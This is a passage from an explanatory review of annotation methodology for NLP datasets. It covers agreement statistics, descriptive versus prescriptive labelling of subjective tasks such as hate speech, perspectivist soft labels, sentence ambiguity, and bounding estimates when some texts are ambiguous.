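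In a fairer approach, the people who will use the data decide what they need to measure and settle the disputed cases on that basis before anyone drafts a revision. Two experts can then label each text separately, with a different reviewer for each version, as Berzak's students did. A third expert can decide any differences that remain after review.

Researchers should report agreement and accuracy for every group, including the accuracy of individual annotators and of the majority vote. It also helps to report the share of texts on which two annotators are both right and the share on which both are wrong. If guidance raises agreement mainly by increasing the share on which both are wrong, it is leading annotators to make the same mistakes.

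Each of these figures needs a confidence interval that reflects the number of texts. Hayes and Krippendorff calculate intervals for alpha by repeatedly drawing random pairs of judgements from the data. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles, with some ratings missing, giving an alpha of 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. That interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats 239 pairs as independent although they come from only 40 articles. Han and Kim instead draw whole source articles or conversations and keep all the judgements about each one together. If only a few people label all the texts, the calculation should also allow for differences between them.

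Detecting a change in accuracy takes more texts than most of the studies have used. In a yes-or-no task, one group must be right and the other wrong on each text where their majority labels differ. Suppose they differ on 20% of the texts. With 200 texts, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 6 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 800 texts. With 20 texts, as in the crowd experiment on the Cold War guidelines, the margin is close to 20 points.

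## When should annotators be left to disagree?

A team can measure accuracy only if each text has a correct label, and for some tasks the correct label depends on whose standard applies. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two aims for such tasks. Descriptive annotation records what the annotators themselves think, while prescriptive annotation has them all apply one view set out in the guidelines.

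A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets are not clearly designed for either purpose. Annotators often get a brief definition and fill the gaps with their own opinions, so the labels neither show the range of opinion nor follow one policy consistently.

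### An experiment with hate speech

To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 UK crowd workers to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the second group's question with only a short definition, which required a tweet to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

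| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Chance agreement calculated from these figures is about 67% to 71% in every group, so a change in the mix of labels does not explain the gain. The group with detailed guidelines was also the only one told to set aside personal feelings and judge objectively. That instruction may have helped, but it doesn't specify which posts qualify, so the guidelines probably account for most of the gain. The gain would likely be smaller on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose only tweets on which an earlier set of three annotators had split 2–1.

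An agreement score of 0.78 is a success for the company, but the same labels are useless to the researcher because they hide differences of opinion. If 8 of 20 annotators find a post hateful but all 20 follow guidelines that exclude it, their labels will match and the researcher won't know that eight of them found it hateful.

Guidance from a language model would have the same effect if it steers annotators towards a label. A suggested label is worse than a written rule in this respect because it can shift the results without anyone stating the view behind it. GPT-4's suggestions, for example, shifted the results on motives for vaccination. A descriptive project can still use guidance that informs annotators without favouring an answer, such as a translation of a slang term.

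### The case for keeping disagreement

Researchers who want to preserve annotators' differing views call their approach perspectivism. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that a majority vote discards the opinions of people who may know most about a text or have most at stake. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that annotator belongs to the community a post is about, the average may be the prejudiced judgement. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that majority labels disproportionately match those of white annotators.

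*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) likewise argues that differences between labels contain information that developers should not throw away. One way to use it is to train a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label. For a yes-or-no question, training typically minimises this quantity, called cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's predicted probability of "yes" and $q$ is the target. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. If three of five annotators say yes, a majority vote sets $q$ to 1, which trains the classifier to be certain, while using the share of annotators who said yes sets $q$ to 0.6.

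Other classifiers predict the answers of individual annotators or groups. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful ones combine what annotators share with what is particular to each, which helps when a person has labelled only a few texts.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, applied the idea to political images. Sirotkina trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 US adults to predict how different groups would evaluate an image, then ran it on protest photographs from an earlier study. For photographs that the earlier study's annotators had scored as more violent, the classifier predicted more favourable views among Republicans and conservatives. A single score for each photograph would hide this political divide.

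The main objection to keeping every label is that it also keeps the mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist projects need new ways to check quality, since they can't treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness. One option is to include a few texts so clear that no reasonable person would disagree about them. Xu and Jurgens cite Valette (2024), a critic of perspectivism, who argues in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* that poor working conditions can make annotators less consistent. Disagreement caused by tiredness could be mistaken for a difference in perspective.

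Statistical methods can help separate genuine disagreement from incompetence. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that estimates how competent each annotator is and looks for groups that consistently choose different labels. It can filter out spam while keeping a separate label for each group. However, it might still treat a view held by only a few members of a group as incompetence.

An annotator's background often isn't enough to predict their labels. Fleisig and colleagues cite one study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation were poor predictors of disagreement. In another, race mattered but gender and education did not, while people's use of social media and their concern about toxic content improved predictions a great deal. Xu and Jurgens warn that a classifier with little data on a group may rely on stereotypes about it.

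Most datasets also have too few labels per text to show how opinion is distributed. If 40% of people find a post hateful, a random panel of five will still have a majority for "hateful" about 32% of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative sample of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. They mention a toxicity study that had up to 641 annotators per text, but it covered only 15 texts.

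### The case for one consistent rule

Röttger and colleagues argue that some uses require everyone to apply the same view, however much people differ. A platform's users could reasonably object if a post stayed up or came down depending on which annotator had labelled similar posts. People can also read a written rule and challenge it. Under a shared rule, disagreement becomes useful for quality control, since it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Social scientists also want consistency so that other teams can reproduce their measurements.

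*Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text, information that most projects don't keep. If a platform later changed one rule, it could find the affected labels without annotating the whole dataset again.

The usual reply is that somebody has to choose the rule. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that minority views can be ignored if marginalised people have no part in the choice, and that annotators' biases can persist even under explicit instructions. A model that writes the guidelines also makes this choice whenever it settles an open question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

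Turning a policy into factual questions can also change the policy. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented four rules, including a dress code and a policy for school meals. For each rule, crowd workers judged 2,000 images or short texts, with 20 people per item in each condition. Some saw the rule and decided whether the item broke it. Others did not see the rule and answered three factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation.

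The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and for dogs in apartment buildings. Some of the difference may come from the counting method, since one careless "yes" out of three was enough to count as a violation. But the difference remained when the researchers told people what the facts were for, so missing context does not fully explain it. A team that has a model split its policy into a checklist could therefore get consistent labels that are stricter than people's own judgement of the policy.

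### Texts with more than one meaning

Annotators can also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, even if they share the same values and read carefully. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies this with AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. The task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or does neither.

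In one pair, the first sentence is about a couple who, in March, plan a wedding for "next December". The second places the wedding in the following year. Of nine crowd workers, three chose "true", four "false" and two "neither". All nine chose "true" when the researchers changed the wording to "December next year", and all nine chose "false" when it was "the coming December".

Across the ambiguous pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.12 for the original sentences and 0.67 for the reworded ones. Before relabelling, the workers also judged whether each rewording was a possible meaning of the original. On average, 93.7% of them accepted all the true meanings. They may have been a little generous, because they also accepted a decoy 46.7% of the time. (The decoy was a machine translation into Yoruba and back, which sometimes kept the original meaning.)

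The result shows that ambiguity causes most of the disagreement on sentences experts have already identified as ambiguous, but not how much disagreement it causes in an ordinary dataset.

People seem to recognise a second meaning more easily than they think of one. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators who could choose several labels for a pair chose only one in 83% of their responses. The pairs were different and many may have been clear, but an "unclear" option alone will probably miss some ambiguous texts. Matching labels can also hide ambiguity. In about 13% of the data in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators chose the same label but gave written reasons that showed they understood the text differently.

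If a couple says their wedding is "next December", a guideline could require annotators to read that as the coming December. The annotators would then agree, but only because of the guideline, and their label would be wrong if the couple meant December of the following year. Such a convention is fine when a project needs only consistent labels. If the project needs to know when the wedding is, annotators need more context, and if there is none, the accurate label is "ambiguous".

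### Reporting a range instead of forcing a label

Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear text as "no" may raise agreement while making the measurement less valid. For texts that remain ambiguous after a team has clarified its rules, as they did in the Cold War task, they propose calculating the lowest and highest results that defensible labels would allow. If $\theta$ is the share of texts with a positive label, the bounds are:

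$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-A_i)Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\right]$$

$N$ is the number of texts, $Y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ has a positive label and 0 otherwise, and $A_i$ is 1 if the text is ambiguous. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as negative, and the upper bound counts every one as positive.

Suppose a team has 100 texts, of which 30 are clearly positive, 50 are clearly negative and 20 are ambiguous. The share of positive texts is between 30% and 50%, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones are counted as positive. Annotators would agree perfectly under a guideline to label all the ambiguous texts negative, which would give 30%, or under one to label them all positive, which would give 50%.

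The width of this range is the share of ambiguous texts, so collecting more texts of the same kind would not narrow it as it would a confidence interval. The range also depends on labeling the clear texts correctly and finding all the ambiguous ones. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating doubtful cases as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow, while counting a clear text as ambiguous only makes it wider.

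In a large collection, people can't check every text for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate the share of ambiguous texts from how often models disagree, then correct that estimate using a random sample reviewed by people. Suppose the models disagree on 15% of 10,000 texts. People review 200 of these 10,000 at random and judge 40 (20%) to be ambiguous, while the models disagree on 30 of the same 200 (15%). The models' figure is 5 points too low in the sample, so the estimate for the whole collection rises from 15% to 20%.

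The authors tried the method on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches, to estimate which countries present it as a security issue. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous. Two standard analyses, which gave every passage a single label, produced fairly precise estimates, but other defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of an association. One of the authors made the final decision about which passages were ambiguous, so another reader might have arrived at a different range of estimates.

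A descriptive project could instead average over the annotators' readings. If 60% of people read each of the 20 ambiguous texts as positive, the average is 30% plus 0.6 × 20%, or 42%. Nakamura and colleagues object that this average is a new quantity, which depends on how much weight each reading gets. Their objection matters if the team wants to know how many texts meet a definition, but not if it wants to know how people read them.

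### Finding out before writing the guidance

A team can choose between descriptive and prescriptive labels before anyone labels a text, because the choice depends on what the team wants to report. To report that "40% of readers find this post hateful", it needs annotators who represent those readers and who get no guidance towards an answer. If it wants to report that "this post breaks our policy", it needs a rule and someone with the authority to set it.

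Kappa alone won't show why annotators disagree, so the team still needs a pilot to find out. Even after the pilots in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, kappa ranged from 0.39 on a yes-or-no question about medical privacy to 0.84 on sorting billing cases into 31 categories. The low figure could reflect unclear texts, differing views or one answer being much more common than the other.

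*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a more informative procedure. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs like those in AmbiEnt and gave a reason for each label. Two months later, they judged whether their own and one another's labels and reasons made sense, without knowing who had written them. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had judged to be their own mistakes, and to 0.69 after they took the other annotators' judgements into account.

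Removing disputed labels is almost bound to raise agreement, so the reasons for removing them are more useful than the final alpha. Of 153 rejected "neither" labels, 92 fell only because the other annotators rejected them, and the people who had chosen them still stood by them. Some of these may be legitimate minority readings. A team could use the same kind of review to decide what guidance to write:

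| An annotator who sees another label and its reason ... | Likely cause | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws their own label | Mistake or missing knowledge | Correct the label; add background if needed |
| Accepts both labels because the rule is vague | Unclear rule | Clarify the rule |
| Accepts both labels because the text has two meanings | Ambiguous text | Add context, or report a range |
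| Understands the other reason but keeps their own label | Difference of view | Keep both labels, or adopt one view openly |

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) suggests a statistical check for the same kind of data. It estimates how much a label's acceptance depends on the text, the person who chose the label, the person judging it and the pairing of those two people. If the text matters most, annotators probably share one standard and find some texts hard. If certain people repeatedly accept each other's labels and reject everyone else's, they probably hold a different view from the rest.

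The answer can depend on how an error is defined, as Chew and colleagues' related analyses of the *VariErr* data show. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between texts (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, error rates varied greatly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between texts (0.05). Both estimates of variation between annotators are rough because there were only four annotators.

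Language models can help find ambiguous texts for the pilot, but they are a poor substitute for annotators. Xu and Jurgens report that giving a model a persona, such as an age and a political affiliation, explains only a small part of the variation between people, and that models' judgements understate human disagreement.

Many projects will find several causes of disagreement at once, and some need both kinds of label. For example, a platform may want to enforce its policy and also know whether users agree with it. It could randomly assign people to two groups, as Röttger and colleagues did, and ask one group to give their own opinions and the other to apply the policy. Comparing the two sets of labels would show which posts the policy and users disagree on most.
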